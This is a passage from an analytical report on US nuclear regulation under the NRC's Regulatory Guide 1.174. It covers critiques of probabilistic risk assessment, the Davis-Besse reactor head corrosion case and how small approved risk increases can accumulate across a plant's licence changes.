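Two years after the NRC issued the guide, Lochbaum (2000) argued in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that PRA calculations were seriously flawed and that the NRC was using them to let plant owners cut tests and inspections. He wanted the NRC to stop doing this until the flaws were corrected.

Lochbaum objected that analysts assumed plants met all safety requirements, although owners reported more than a thousand violations a year. They also assumed that designs had no faults, that ageing did no damage, that reactor vessels could not fail and that workers made fewer mistakes than experience showed. He also compared the published results for similar plants:

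| Plants | Difference in calculated results |
|---|---|
| Callaway and Wolf Creek | Some events 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway |
| Indian Point 3 and Indian Point 2 | Accident more than 25 percent more likely at Indian Point 3 |
| Watts Bar and Sequoyah | Accident about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar, later revised to twice as likely |

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*, rejected most of this, replying that the number of violations meant little without an assessment of their effects. In one study, the share of design-basis violations with some safety significance fell from about 8 percent in 1990 to about 1 percent in 1998. But the committee defined significance as a possible change in CDF of several per million reactor-years, which is as large as many increases in Region II.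 Even a small share of violations could therefore matter to a plant near the ceiling.

The committee also denied that analysts assume reactor vessels cannot fail. It said regulations kept the frequency of vessel failure well below five per million reactor-years, too low to contribute much to the total. It acknowledged that some early studies had been very optimistic about human error, but said NRC reviewers had caught this and many experts thought PRAs gave operators too little credit. Human error remained one of the larger sources of uncertainty.

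The committee pointed out that the paired plants often differ in equipment, procedures and management. These differences are a reasonable explanation for some of the gaps, but the committee conceded that results also depend on who does the analysis. The Watts Bar revision supports Lochbaum on this point, because recalculation reduced the ratio from 13 to two, and design differences between the plants cannot easily explain so large a change.

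A later Union of Concerned Scientists article, *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Then and Now*, describes an even larger disagreement. It cites figures from a 1982 NRC report in which the agency's estimate of the risk from a fire at the Browns Ferry plant was about 100 times the industry's. The article attributes the gaps of that period to immature models and a lack of data, both of which have since improved.

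The advisory committee agreed with Lochbaum that PRAs needed quality standards, that many covered fires and shutdown poorly, and that analysts should also study accidents in spent-fuel pools. It accepted that some PRAs were deficient but doubted that owners would use those to support licence changes, since NRC reviewers examine a PRA more closely the more a decision relies on it. It also noted that Lochbaum had to use outdated summaries because the public could not see the current PRAs, and said the NRC should fix this.

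The committee was right that refusing to use PRA would leave the NRC with less information, because traditional analysis has many of the same gaps and doesn't measure them. Lochbaum's evidence gives more reason to doubt a plant's total CDF than a small ΔCDF, in which many errors cancel. But the change could affect parts of the model that contain optimistic assumptions about human error or ageing, and those errors would not cancel.

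### What the accident record suggests

Past accidents provide a rough check on calculated totals. Commercial reactors worldwide had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years by March 2011, when three reactor cores melted at Fukushima in Japan after an earthquake and tsunami. The estimate depends on how one counts the accidents:

| Accidents counted | Number | Core melts per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
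| Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, before Fukushima | 2 | 1.4 × 10^-4 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 2.1 × 10^-4 |
| The same, with each Fukushima reactor counted | 5 | 3.4 × 10^-4 |

All three estimates are above the NRC's ceiling of 10^-4, but they are very uncertain because they are based on so few accidents. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 × 10^-5 to 5 × 10^-4 with two accidents, and from about 4 × 10^-5 to 6 × 10^-4 with three. Counting the Fukushima reactors separately is misleading for this purpose, because one tsunami disabled them all.

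If every reactor had been at the ceiling of 10^-4, there would have been an 18 percent chance of three or more separate accidents in that time. The record is therefore compatible with a world average at that level. If the average had been 10^-5, the chance would have been less than one in 2,000, so an average that low is hard to believe.

A defender of US PRAs can fairly reply that a world average does not describe any particular American plant. Chernobyl's reactor was designed very differently, and owners and regulators made changes after each accident. But Fukushima shows the danger of judging a plant mainly by its equipment failures, because a flood can disable several layers of protection at once.

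Reactor operating experience is too short to test the small risk increases that plant owners request. An increase of 10^-6 means one extra core damage accident in a million reactor-years, which is about 70 times the world's total operating experience up to Fukushima.

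## The conditions beyond the numbers, and the Davis-Besse case

A low ΔCDF means only that the accidents in the model would become slightly more frequent. The model can be wrong or incomplete, so the NRC expects a change to satisfy four other principles however small the calculated increase. The change must comply with the regulations, be consistent with defence in depth and keep sufficient safety margins, and the owner must monitor its effects.

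In late 2001, NRC staff applied all five principles to Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that probably had cracked tubes in the lid of its reactor vessel. They initially concluded that it failed four of them, yet the NRC let the plant run for about seven weeks past the inspection deadline.

### Compliance and safety margins

A plant must comply with the regulations even if its risk figures are good. The NRC presumes that a plant has adequate defence in depth before the change. If the plant is already out of compliance, or new information shows that its licensing basis is deficient, the owner should correct the problem.

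A safety margin is the gap between what equipment must do and what it can do. The NRC considers margins sufficient if the plant still meets the engineering codes and the limits in its safety analysis. An owner may propose new limits, but they must leave enough room for uncertainty in the analysis and data.

Suppose the safety analysis requires a pump to deliver 500 gallons a minute, and it delivers 560. If a change cut the measured flow to 510, the pump would still appear to meet the requirement. But if the flow meter can be off by 5 percent, the true flow might be only 485. A PRA would probably not show the lost margin, because it usually models a pump as either working or failed.

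### The seven defence-in-depth considerations

The NRC describes a plant's defence in depth as four layers: a robust design that limits disturbances, systems that stop a disturbance from damaging the core, a containment that holds in radioactive material, and emergency measures that protect the public if the material escapes. Under Revision 3 of the guide, the owner evaluates a change against seven considerations:

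1. Keep a reasonable balance among the four layers.
2. Avoid relying too heavily on procedures and staff programmes to make up for weaker equipment.
3. Preserve redundancy, independence and diversity in safety systems.
4. Preserve defences against common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components.
5. Maintain several physical barriers against a release.
6. Preserve defences against human error.
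7. Continue to meet the intent of the plant's design criteria.

The owner should address all seven, even if only to explain briefly why one does not apply. PRA results can support the argument about balance among the layers but cannot be its only basis.

A change can pass on the chart and still raise a problem under the other conditions, as with the two diesel generators from the earlier example. Plant C's owner wants more time for repairs, which would add 1.6 × 10^-6 to CDF. Suppose the extra time would also let the owner hire one contractor to overhaul both generators in consecutive weeks, whereas different crews now do the work months apart.

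For the fourth consideration, the owner checks whether the change introduces a new shared cause of failure, makes an existing one more likely, creates a new link between components or weakens an existing defence. A crew that misunderstood one step of the overhaul could now put the same fault into both generators. The PRA would not reflect this if the analyst left the shared-cause probability at 0.001. Even if that figure doubled to 0.002, ΔCDF would rise only to 4.6 × 10^-6, still in Region II. The owner could restore the lost defence by using separate crews, or by running the first generator for a month before opening the second.

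Now suppose the owner wants to replace one generator with a portable one, kept in a shed, that workers would tow into place and connect during a blackout. If the analyst estimates that this arrangement would be as reliable as the old generator, ΔCDF is about zero and the chart gives no reason to refuse. But the request is poor under the second consideration, because the plant would depend on a procedure instead of an installed machine. The NRC may consider such reliance excessive. It could more easily accept the portable generator as a temporary backup during a repair.

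### Why the NRC rewrote this guidance

The Commission wanted wording precise enough for people to interpret and apply defence in depth consistently. Its 2011 instruction came in a decision about emergency cooling pumps. To work properly during an accident, some of these pumps may need the pressure that builds up inside the containment. At such a plant, a leaking containment could also disable the pumps that protect the core, so the layers of defence are not fully independent.

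The industry worried that precise wording would become prescriptive. NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285* records that the Nuclear Energy Institute objected to the word "factors" in the 2017 draft, arguing that the Commission had decided in 2016 against formal agency-wide criteria for adequate defence in depth. The staff changed the word to "considerations".

The institute also wanted to delete the seventh consideration, because nobody had defined the "intent" of the design criteria and the regulations already covered the criteria themselves. The staff kept it. When the institute asked whether small effects on several considerations could together be significant, the staff agreed and revised the text.

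The new guidance is more precise about what an owner must examine than about how much loss is acceptable. Reviewers must still interpret words such as "reasonable", "adequate" and "significantly", so two of them could agree on every fact about the portable generator and still disagree about whether to allow it.

### Monitoring and phased changes

After a change is in place, monitoring can reveal that the analysis behind it was wrong. The NRC wants assurance that the owner is measuring something that reflects the added risk, that the limits are reasonable, and that monitoring will detect deterioration long before it threatens public health. How well the owner can monitor a change also affects how widely the owner should apply it. An owner who is unsure of the analysis can phase the change in.

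Suppose an owner wants to test 200 valves once a year instead of every three months. In the past, one test in 1,000 has found a stuck valve, so the owner expects 0.2 failures a year. If the longer interval raises the failure rate to one in 100, there is an 87 percent chance of at least one failure in the first year. But one failure would be weak evidence that the rate had risen, because there is an 18 percent chance of at least one even if the rate has not changed.

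If the owner starts with only 50 valves, the chance of seeing a failure in the first year drops to 39 percent, so the problem may take longer to notice. But the other 150 valves stay on the old schedule, which limits the harm if the change is a mistake.

### Suspected cracks at Davis-Besse

The fullest account of the case is *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company owned Davis-Besse, which is on Lake Erie about 20 miles east of Toledo. The reactor vessel's head was a steel cap 18 feet across and six inches thick. Sixty-nine vertical tubes called nozzles passed through it, most of them for the control rods that regulate the nuclear reaction.

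In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around the circumference of several nozzles. Such a crack can make a nozzle snap and shoot out of the head, leaving a hole through which cooling water escapes. In August the NRC asked the owners of the 12 most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy asked to wait until April 2002, after a refuelling shutdown planned for 31 March.

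NRC staff had good reason to suspect that Davis-Besse was already leaking. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and three had circumferential cracks. FirstEnergy had not recently examined all the nozzles at Davis-Besse, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. The plant's technical specifications prohibited any such leak.

According to GAO, the NRC decided that it could not order a shutdown because of a leak without direct proof of one, which only a shutdown could provide. The NRC (2004) disputed this in its reply to a draft of the report, saying that nobody had raised a legal objection to the order and that it had not held the order back for lack of a legal basis. The staff had drafted the order on other grounds, that a potentially hazardous condition might exist.

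### What the staff concluded about each principle

The NRC had no guidance specifically for such a decision, so the staff used Regulatory Guide 1.174. The staff's view in September 2001 differed greatly from the written evaluation the NRC sent to FirstEnergy in December 2002, a year after the decision.

| Principle | Staff view in September 2001 | Evaluation of December 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | Met | Met, because the owner's inspections followed the engineering code |
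| Defence in depth | Not met, because the required inspections could miss cracks | Met, because all three barriers against a release were intact and reliable |
| Safety margins | Not met, for the same reason | Met, because even the largest circumferential cracks found at similar reactors left considerable strength |
| Small increase in risk | Not met, because the estimate was near an unacceptable level and highly uncertain | Met, after comparison with the guide |
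| Monitoring | Not met, because the required inspections were inadequate | Not addressed; the NRC later called it irrelevant to a decision lasting six weeks |

The three barriers were the fuel's metal cladding, the reactor vessel with its cooling system, and the containment. By December 2002 the serious damage to the vessel was widely known, so the evaluation presumably describes what the staff believed when they made the decision.

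GAO reported that at some point in autumn 2001 the staff also concluded that the plant probably failed the first principle, but GAO could not find out why. The NRC replied that its staff believed FirstEnergy was meeting the regulations. According to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), which campaigns against nuclear power, the staff wrote in a 30 November assessment that monitoring would not happen until the inspection. NIRS also cited a status report from that day as evidence that the plant met none of the principles with confidence.

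### The compromise

The NRC was close to ordering a shutdown. In a memorandum titled *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, Collins, the head of the reactor regulation office, mentioned that inspectors had recently found another circumferential crack at a similar plant. At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary.

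FirstEnergy replied the next day. It offered to shut down by 16 February, to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and to lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit to slow the cracking. It also promised to keep backup safety systems available as much as possible, according to a draft NRC note.

In *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, Travers told the commissioners that the staff now had enough information to justify operation until 16 February. NIRS published a critique objecting that this reversed an earlier determination, which the staff had reached after much more deliberation.

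GAO found no formal analysis of how the new measures affected the plant's compliance with the five principles. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", because a slightly lower temperature would hardly affect crack growth in seven weeks. The staff gave more weight to the dedicated operator, but later learned that FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone with other duties. Some staff remained concerned about the delay, although none told managers that the cracks were probably severe enough to eject a nozzle.

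### Two ways to read the risk estimate

The staff estimated that a cracked nozzle would cause a loss of cooling water 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such an accident would damage the core, 0.0027. Multiplying them gives:

0.02 per year × 0.0027 = 5.4 × 10^-5 per year.

The plant's baseline CDF was between 4 × 10^-5 and 6.6 × 10^-5, so the suspected cracks roughly doubled the expected frequency of core damage.

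GAO compared 5.4 × 10^-5 with the chart and placed it in Region I, at more than five times the upper limit for an increase. The NRC called that figure an intermediate step. Because the plant would run for only about seven weeks, the NRC multiplied the figure by that fraction of a year and reported an average annual increase of about 5 × 10^-6, which is in Region II. It calculated the corresponding increase for large early releases as 5 × 10^-8, which counts as very small.

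The NRC was right that seven weeks of exposure is less dangerous than a year. But, as with the earlier pump repair, an annual average can hide a brief, severe condition. GAO pointed out that separate NRC guidance for relaxing technical specifications suggested a limit of 5 × 10^-7 on the added probability of core damage, a tenth of the staff's figure. The NRC replied that this limit applied only to equipment repair times and was meant to prevent very high risks lasting a few hours. That left the staff with no numerical limit designed for a single seven-week exposure.

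The arithmetic was also rough. According to GAO, the staff treated seven weeks as a tenth of a year, which gave 5.4 × 10^-6, and the NRC said it then lowered this to 5 × 10^-6 to account for uncertainties. Using the actual period of 47 days gives 7 × 10^-6. That is still in Region II, but a modest error in the inputs would put it in Region I, even by the NRC's method. For example, if the nozzle accident were expected 0.03 times a year instead of 0.02, the annual average would be slightly over 10^-5.

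The staff did not analyse the uncertainty in their estimate. GAO's three consultants, all professors of nuclear engineering, thought the uncertainty would have been large enough to make the estimate of questionable value. Some officials accepted the February date largely because of the estimate, one ignored it, and another wanted the shutdown order because the data on cracking were too poor.

### The cavity in the reactor head

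FirstEnergy shut the plant down in mid-February 2002. Workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the vessel head and found three cracked nozzles, consistent with the staff's predictions. On 7 March they also found a cavity the size of a pineapple beside one of the nozzles. Acid had eaten through the six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-sixteenths of an inch thick to hold back the reactor's pressurised water. The lining, which was not designed for this, had bulged and begun to crack.

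The acid came from the cooling water, which contains boron to help control the nuclear reaction. NRC staff had assumed that leaking water would flash into steam and leave dry, harmless crystals. Instead, some of the water stayed liquid, and the acid in it became more concentrated. NRC investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years.

The risk estimate covered only circumferential cracks that might eject a nozzle. It left out corrosion, a serious example of completeness uncertainty. The consultants thought the staff should have anticipated corrosion, since French plants had experienced it and industry tests had shown how quickly boric acid could corrode steel. The NRC replied that none of the six similar plants with leaks had corroded heads, and that its staff understood FirstEnergy had been cleaning the head. It added that a shutdown on 31 December would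 have revealed the same corrosion.

There had been many warning signs. GAO reported that workers cleaned boric acid from the containment's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and that the acid clogged the filters on radiation monitors hundreds of times. The filters also collected rust. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the head in 2000. The inspector did not remember them, and said he would not have considered them significant at the time.

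Meanwhile, the plant was receiving the NRC's best performance rating. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of unidentified leakage from the cooling system. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of that limit, so the limit was too loose to catch the leak that destroyed the head.

### The estimate and the later assessments

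In May 2004 the NRC released a preliminary estimate that the damaged head could have lasted two to 13 months after 16 February. It cautioned that the pattern of cracks and the rates of corrosion were uncertain. At the low end, the head would have failed in mid-April, about two weeks after the shutdown date FirstEnergy originally wanted.

A failure of the lining would not necessarily have melted the core, because emergency cooling systems might have replaced the lost water. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which assesses how close past events came to core damage, later estimated the added probability of core damage at about 6 × 10^-3 for the year before the shutdown. That is about 110 times the 5.4 × 10^-5 that the staff had calculated for a full year of operation.

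The two figures cover different problems, since the later one also includes faults in the emergency cooling equipment. On FirstEnergy's figure of 0.0027, even if the head had been certain to break, the staff's estimate would have risen only 50-fold. Still, an error that large is far beyond what the staff could have found by trying slightly different crack growth rates.

### The inquiries

The NRC's lessons-learned task force reported in September 2002 that the agency, FirstEnergy and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience at other plants. It also found that information from FirstEnergy was inconsistent with what the task force later discovered, and that the NRC might have found the damage a few months earlier if it had known this. One of the task force's 51 recommendations was to review how well risk methods handle passive components such as reactor vessels. By March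 2004 the NRC had postponed that work indefinitely for lack of resources.

The task force did not examine the shutdown decision in detail because the NRC's inspector general was doing so. According to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*, the inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for FirstEnergy's finances. In the finding as the NRC quoted it, the inspector general acknowledged that reducing unnecessary burden was an agency goal. But the August request had been meant to get vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year for public safety.

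*Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) is the chairman's reply on behalf of the Commission. The commissioners unanimously accepted one of the five findings in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the claim about money, partly because the NRC had kept no record of key meetings, including the one where it made the decision. GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, but did not necessarily question it, given how little the NRC knew at the time.

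Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, and the shutdown and preparations for restart cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

### Whether the guide suited the decision

GAO argued that the staff had used guidance meant for a different purpose. The guide had no instructions for weighing the principles against one another, or for what to do if a plant failed some of them. GAO recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions that would set out the factors to consider, their weights and the standard of evidence.

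The NRC disagreed, saying that its technical specifications and other rules already covered the vast majority of situations. In a unique case, senior managers would consult the experts and decide, using Regulatory Guide 1.174 for the risk information. The agency considered it a strength to combine risk figures with engineering judgement.

To apply the guide, the staff had classed the suspected cracks as a "special circumstance", meaning that new information reveals a much greater potential for a known hazard. Revision 1 of the guide, which the NRC issued a year after the decision, discusses such circumstances only for licence changes that an owner has requested, and FirstEnergy had not requested one. But it also recommends its principles for a broader range of activities, which gives the NRC's position some support.

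The principles were relevant, since anyone deciding whether to let the plant run would want to know about its barriers, its margins and the added risk. The harder problem was that failing them had a different effect than it would in a licence application. There, the owner must make the case for a change, so an applicant who failed four of the five principles could expect a refusal, which would leave the plant as it was. At Davis-Besse, the plant would keep running unless the NRC acted, so the same doubts worked in FirstEnergy's favour.

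The chart was also a poor fit because it is meant for comparing a proposed change with a plant whose condition is known. At Davis-Besse, the "change" was a defect of unknown size, and the best evidence about it would come from the inspection that FirstEnergy wanted to postpone.

Fixed weights for each principle, as GAO proposed, would be hard to set for unforeseen situations. A simpler rule would have addressed the main weakness by requiring a plant to shut down by the deadline if the staff concluded that it failed a principle, unless they recorded what new evidence changed their minds.

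## Keeping small increases from adding up

At Davis-Besse, risk rose because of one large defect that nobody had modelled. A plant's risk can also rise through a long series of NRC-approved changes that each add very little. The limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174 apply to one request at a time, and an owner may always make another. The NRC relies mainly on tracking the increases to keep them from adding up, and since 2011 it has asked owners to report less about past changes than it did in 1998.

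### One change made as two requests

In the earlier example, longer repairs for two diesel generators added 1.6 × 10^-6 to CDF, a Region II increase. Suppose the owner asks for longer repairs on one generator this year and the other next year.

| | Unavailability of each generator | Chance of having neither | Accident frequency per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.03 and 0.03 | 0.0019 | 5.7 × 10^-6 | |
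| After the first request | 0.038 and 0.03 | 0.00214 | 6.4 × 10^-6 | 7.2 × 10^-7 |
| After the second request | 0.038 and 0.038 | 0.002444 | 7.3 × 10^-6 | 9.1 × 10^-7 |

Each increase is below 10^-6 and falls in Region III, although the plant ends up the same as it would have after the single request. If a tenth of these accidents cause a large early release, both LERF increases also count as very small.

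At Plant C, which is well below the ceiling, splitting the request only spares the owner an assessment of total risk. But at Plant D, which has a CDF of 1.3 × 10^-4, the single request was in Region I, so the NRC would not normally consider it, and the owner had to settle for half the extra repair time or install larger batteries. If the owner splits the request, the NRC can consider both halves, and Plant D gets the full extension without any compensating improvement.

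The second increase is larger than the first because each generator is the other's backup. If the owner calculated the increase from the second request with a PRA that still had the first generator at 0.03, the result would again be 7.2 × 10^-7. The two figures would add up to 1.44 × 10^-6, about 12 percent less than the true total increase. The NRC calls such interactions synergistic effects.

An owner can produce the same result without trying to evade anything. One team may ask for more time to make repairs, and five years later another may ask to test valves less often, each with a sound case.

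### Sixty-seven steps to the ceiling

Plant C starts with a CDF of 4 × 10^-5. After 66 increases of 9 × 10^-7, its CDF would be 9.94 × 10^-5, and the 67th would raise it above the ceiling, to 1.003 × 10^-4. The 68th would still be in Region III, so the NRC would consider it regardless of the plant's total CDF.

The ceiling eventually blocks larger increases. If each increase were 9 × 10^-6, the seventh would take Plant C to 1.03 × 10^-4, and the eighth would be in Region I. The ceiling therefore limits accumulation in Region II but sets no fixed limit in Region III. There, the NRC shifts its focus to reducing risk only if the total seems to be considerably above the ceiling, and 1.003 × 10^-4 is only slightly above it.

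Sixty-seven requests is a large number for one plant. *Safety and Operational Benefits of Risk-Informed Initiatives* (Gaertner, Canavan and True, 2008), a paper for EPRI, reports nearly 100 approved risk-informed changes to individual technical specifications over the previous ten years. That is about one per reactor, though owners also made other kinds of risk-informed change. A more realistic concern is a plant that starts near the ceiling. Starting from 9.5 × 10^-5, it would cross the ceiling after six increases of 9 × 10^-7.

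### From a limit on the sum to a duty to track it

The fourth principle of the 1997 draft guide required that proposed increases "and their cumulative effect" be small and not cause a plant to exceed the safety goals.

That December, the NRC staff recommended allowing very small increases at any plant on two conditions. The agency would establish "a cumulative acceptance guideline", for which the staff proposed no figure, and the cumulative effect would be tracked.

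In its March 1998 reply, the NRC's Commission kept the tracking condition but did not mention a cumulative guideline. The existing ceilings don't stop very small increases, though the commissioners may have thought they were enough.

When the NRC issued the guide that July, the fourth principle no longer mentioned cumulative effect. The staff had moved it to a list of expectations for the decision process, which should track and consider the effect. This is weaker than the draft, under which a reviewer could have found that a request failed the fourth principle because the total increase in risk had become too large. The final guide requires the reviewer to consider the total but gives no figure to compare it with.

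A footnote in the NRC's 2002 revision weakens the restraint further by treating a change that meets the chart's guidelines as meeting the intent of the safety goal policy. Read literally, the footnote means that a Region III increase satisfies that part of the fourth principle no matter how many came before it. The 2018 revision has the same provision.

| Version of the guide | Effects to track | Earlier changes the owner should report |
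|---|---|---|
| July 1998 | The cumulative effect of changes | All those submitted for NRC approval |
| November 2002 | The same | The same |
| May 2011 | The same, with reductions in risk named as well as increases | Only those not yet in the baseline PRA |
| January 2018 | The same as in 2011 | The same as in 2011 |

The NRC made the most important change to the reporting in 2011. Until then, an owner following the guide gave reviewers the full history of its submitted changes with each new request. Since then, it has had to report only the changes not yet included in its PRA.

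### What the owner submits now

Under Revision 3, the NRC expects four kinds of information about those outstanding changes:

- the calculated change in CDF and LERF for each, and the equipment or procedures it affects
- any qualitative arguments the owner used to justify it
- any compensating measures or other commitments
- a summary of monitoring results, and how the owner has used them in the PRA or the new request.

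The qualitative arguments matter because a calculated total leaves out some effects. For example, an owner may have justified one change by its operators' skill and another by the same operators' spare time. Each argument could be sound on its own, but together they might rely on the same few people twice.

The owner may also list past changes that reduced risk. The NRC says tracking is partly meant to show whether an owner uses PRA only to "systematically increase risk" or also to reduce it where that is cost-effective.

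The list covers only changes that needed NRC approval. Owners also make many changes that do not need approval, such as replacing a pump or rewriting a procedure. Reviewers learn of these changes through the PRA, which should represent the plant as built and operated, including earlier changes to its licensing basis. An up-to-date PRA therefore covers changes that the list omits.

### How updating the PRA absorbs past increases

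Suppose the NRC has approved ten increases of 9 × 10^-7 at Plant C, and the owner now requests an eleventh. The reviewer sees different information depending on whether the owner has updated the PRA.

| | PRA not yet updated | PRA updated for the ten changes | PRA updated for the changes and for new failure data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline CDF | 4.0 × 10^-5 | 4.9 × 10^-5 | 3.7 × 10^-5 |
| Earlier increases to report | Ten, totalling 9 × 10^-6 | None | None |
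| New increase | 9 × 10^-7 | 9 × 10^-7 | 9 × 10^-7 |

In the last column, new data on equipment failures have lowered the calculated CDF by 1.2 × 10^-5. The baseline is now lower than it was before the ten changes, even though those changes still add risk.

This is the right way to apply the ceiling, because the plant's neighbours bear its total risk, however it came about. A reviewer who added the ten increases to an updated baseline would count them twice. But updating the baseline removes information needed to apply the incremental criterion. The owner measures each new increase from a baseline that already contains the earlier ones, and so assesses the eleventh as if it were the first.

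Adding up the figures from old applications would not fully restore that information, because they come from different versions of the model. For example, if the grid fails half as often as the analyst assumed, the longer generator repairs add 8 × 10^-7 to CDF instead of 1.6 × 10^-6. A better method would be to run the current PRA with the original requirements put back and compare the result with the plant's current risk. The difference would show how much risk all the relaxations combined add at today's plant, including their interactions.

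Owners should have most of the material for such a calculation, since the guide calls for them to keep the analyses behind each change as lifetime records. The NRC maintains its own risk models of every operating US plant, although many don't include fires.

A fixed limit on this sum would close the gap that the Commission left in 1998. With a limit of 10^-5, for instance, Plant C could make 11 changes of 9 × 10^-7 before it had to offset the next one. However, a plant with a very low total risk could use up its allowance while a riskier plant that had requested no changes still had all of its own. A cumulative limit would therefore have to supplement the ceiling rather than replace it.

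### The protections that remain

The ceiling still applies to Region II, but it works only if the baseline is up to date or the reviewer adds the outstanding changes to it.

Management review is the main safeguard against splitting one change into smaller requests. When a result approaches a guideline, the owner should describe the cumulative impact of previous changes and the trends in CDF and LERF. Both halves of the generator request are close to 10^-6, so the reviewer of the second half should learn about the first. The reviewer could then treat them as a single Region II change, because the NRC deliberately left itself discretion at the boundaries.

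The safeguard is weakest for the smallest increases, which attract the least attention. At a plant well below the ceiling, an increase of 2 × 10^-7 is not near any boundary and may not prompt questions about earlier increases. The danger to any one plant is remote, though, because it would take 300 such increases to bring Plant C to the ceiling.

Equipment monitoring can detect accumulated risk that adding up the calculated increases would miss. When owners put changes into effect, the NRC's main concern is that relaxing requirements for a large class of components could cause unexpected deterioration, perhaps with one cause disabling many of them. If the calculations for 200 valves all assume that the failure rate won't change, only the valves' later performance can show that the assumption is wrong. Owners need not routinely send monitoring results to the NRC but should keep them on site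 for inspectors.

Owners should also have procedures for corrective action when the information behind an earlier decision changes or proves wrong. These procedures partly address the Commission's January 1997 question about what happens when an updated PRA makes an approved change look unacceptable, but the guide sets no CDF or LERF value at which the owner must reverse the change.

### What happened to risk across the fleet

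The calculated risk of US plants fell after 1998, though it might have been expected to rise if approved increases had accumulated on a large scale. Gaertner and colleagues report that average CDF dropped nearly fivefold between 1992 and 2005. The average was 3.2 × 10^-5 in 2000 and 2.0 × 10^-5 in 2005. By 2020 the industry estimated that it had fallen tenfold since 1992.

These averages make the worst case implausible for the fleet as a whole. Sixty-seven increases of 9 × 10^-7 would add 6 × 10^-5 to a plant's CDF, three times the 2005 average. But a smaller accumulation could have gone unnoticed, because the averages show only the net change. If improvements had removed 1.5 × 10^-5 between 2000 and 2005 while relaxations added 3 × 10^-6, the average would have fallen by the same 1.2 × 10^-5.

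Part of the decline also comes from changes in the models. Gaertner and colleagues name better PRA models as one cause, alongside better equipment performance, plant improvements and the use of risk information. The 1992 figures were also rough. They come from studies that plant owners did after the NRC asked them to look for weaknesses, and some of those studies were too simple to give more than general insights.

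To separate performance from modelling, the EPRI paper describes an experiment with one of the NRC's own PRA models. Analysts replaced its old industry-wide data with recent data and left out later improvements to equipment and procedures. The calculated CDF fell about fourfold. The contributions from five kinds of initiating event fell by very different factors, while the contribution from one other kind rose by a negligible amount:

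| Initiating event | Reduction in its contribution to CDF |
|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 2 times |
| Medium-sized break in the cooling system | 3 times |
| Large break in the cooling system | 14 times |
| Reactor trip with the normal heat-removal system available | 16 times |
| Relief valve opening by mistake | 50 times |

The paper concludes that performance data, more than changes to the models, account for much of the decline. This is reasonable for reactor trips, which happen often enough to measure a change in their rate. It is less convincing for large breaks, which are so rare that a 14-fold reduction must largely reflect a new estimate of their frequency rather than fewer actual breaks. New data can therefore lower the calculated risk either because plants have become safer or because analysts had overestimated the danger. The experiment also used only one model, so the fourfold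 figure may not hold for other plants.

Such data continue to change. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* is the third update of a set of failure rates for risk models and includes data through 2020. The original mostly used data from 1998 to 2002. When an owner adopts a new set, the plant's baseline risk estimate shifts even if nothing at the plant has changed.

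An NRC review supports the general direction of the industry's figures but is more cautious. Thaggard's *Perspective on Safety Improvements for Commercial Nuclear Power Plants*, a set of slides from the agency's research office, reports a large reduction in average CDF since the early plant studies, with smaller improvements after 2000 than in the 1990s. The EPRI figures show the same pattern. CDF fell roughly threefold from 1992 to 2000 and by less than 40 percent over the next five years. Most of the improvement by 2005 therefore came before the guide could have had much effect.

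Thaggard looked at 51 measures of safety. Eight had clearly improved, including the frequency of grid failures, and 32 showed no trend. One, the time needed to restore grid power, had worsened. In the generator example, if grid failures became half as frequent but the chance of not restoring power in time rose from 0.1 to 0.15, the accident frequency would fall by only a quarter.

The reduction in CDF that Thaggard describes covers only internal events, such as equipment failures and pipe breaks. Earthquakes and other external hazards can add significantly to a plant's risk. Relaxing a requirement can also increase the risk from these hazards, as in the earlier earthquake example, and the published trend would not include that increase.

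The industry has sometimes credited the use of risk information itself with improving performance. An earlier EPRI paper, from 2001, appeared to promote a direct link between the two, according to an NRC memorandum. One plausible mechanism is the Maintenance Rule, an NRC regulation under which owners monitor their most important equipment and assess the risk of maintenance before they begin it. According to Gaertner and colleagues, this made important equipment more reliable and more often available. But the Maintenance Rule is separate from Regulatory Guide 1.174, so its benefits are weak evidence of the effect of approving risk increases. Gaertner and colleagues also acknowledge that individual changes to the technical specifications often left equipment out of service for longer, but they say that other controls offset this.

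Nobody appears to have published a plant-by-plant tally of the increases approved since 1998. The fleet average is a poor substitute because one reactor can exceed the ceiling while the average stays low. If 99 of 100 reactors had a CDF of 1.9 × 10^-5 and one was above the ceiling at 1.19 × 10^-4, the average would be 2.0 × 10^-5.

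## How the guidelines have been used in licence amendments

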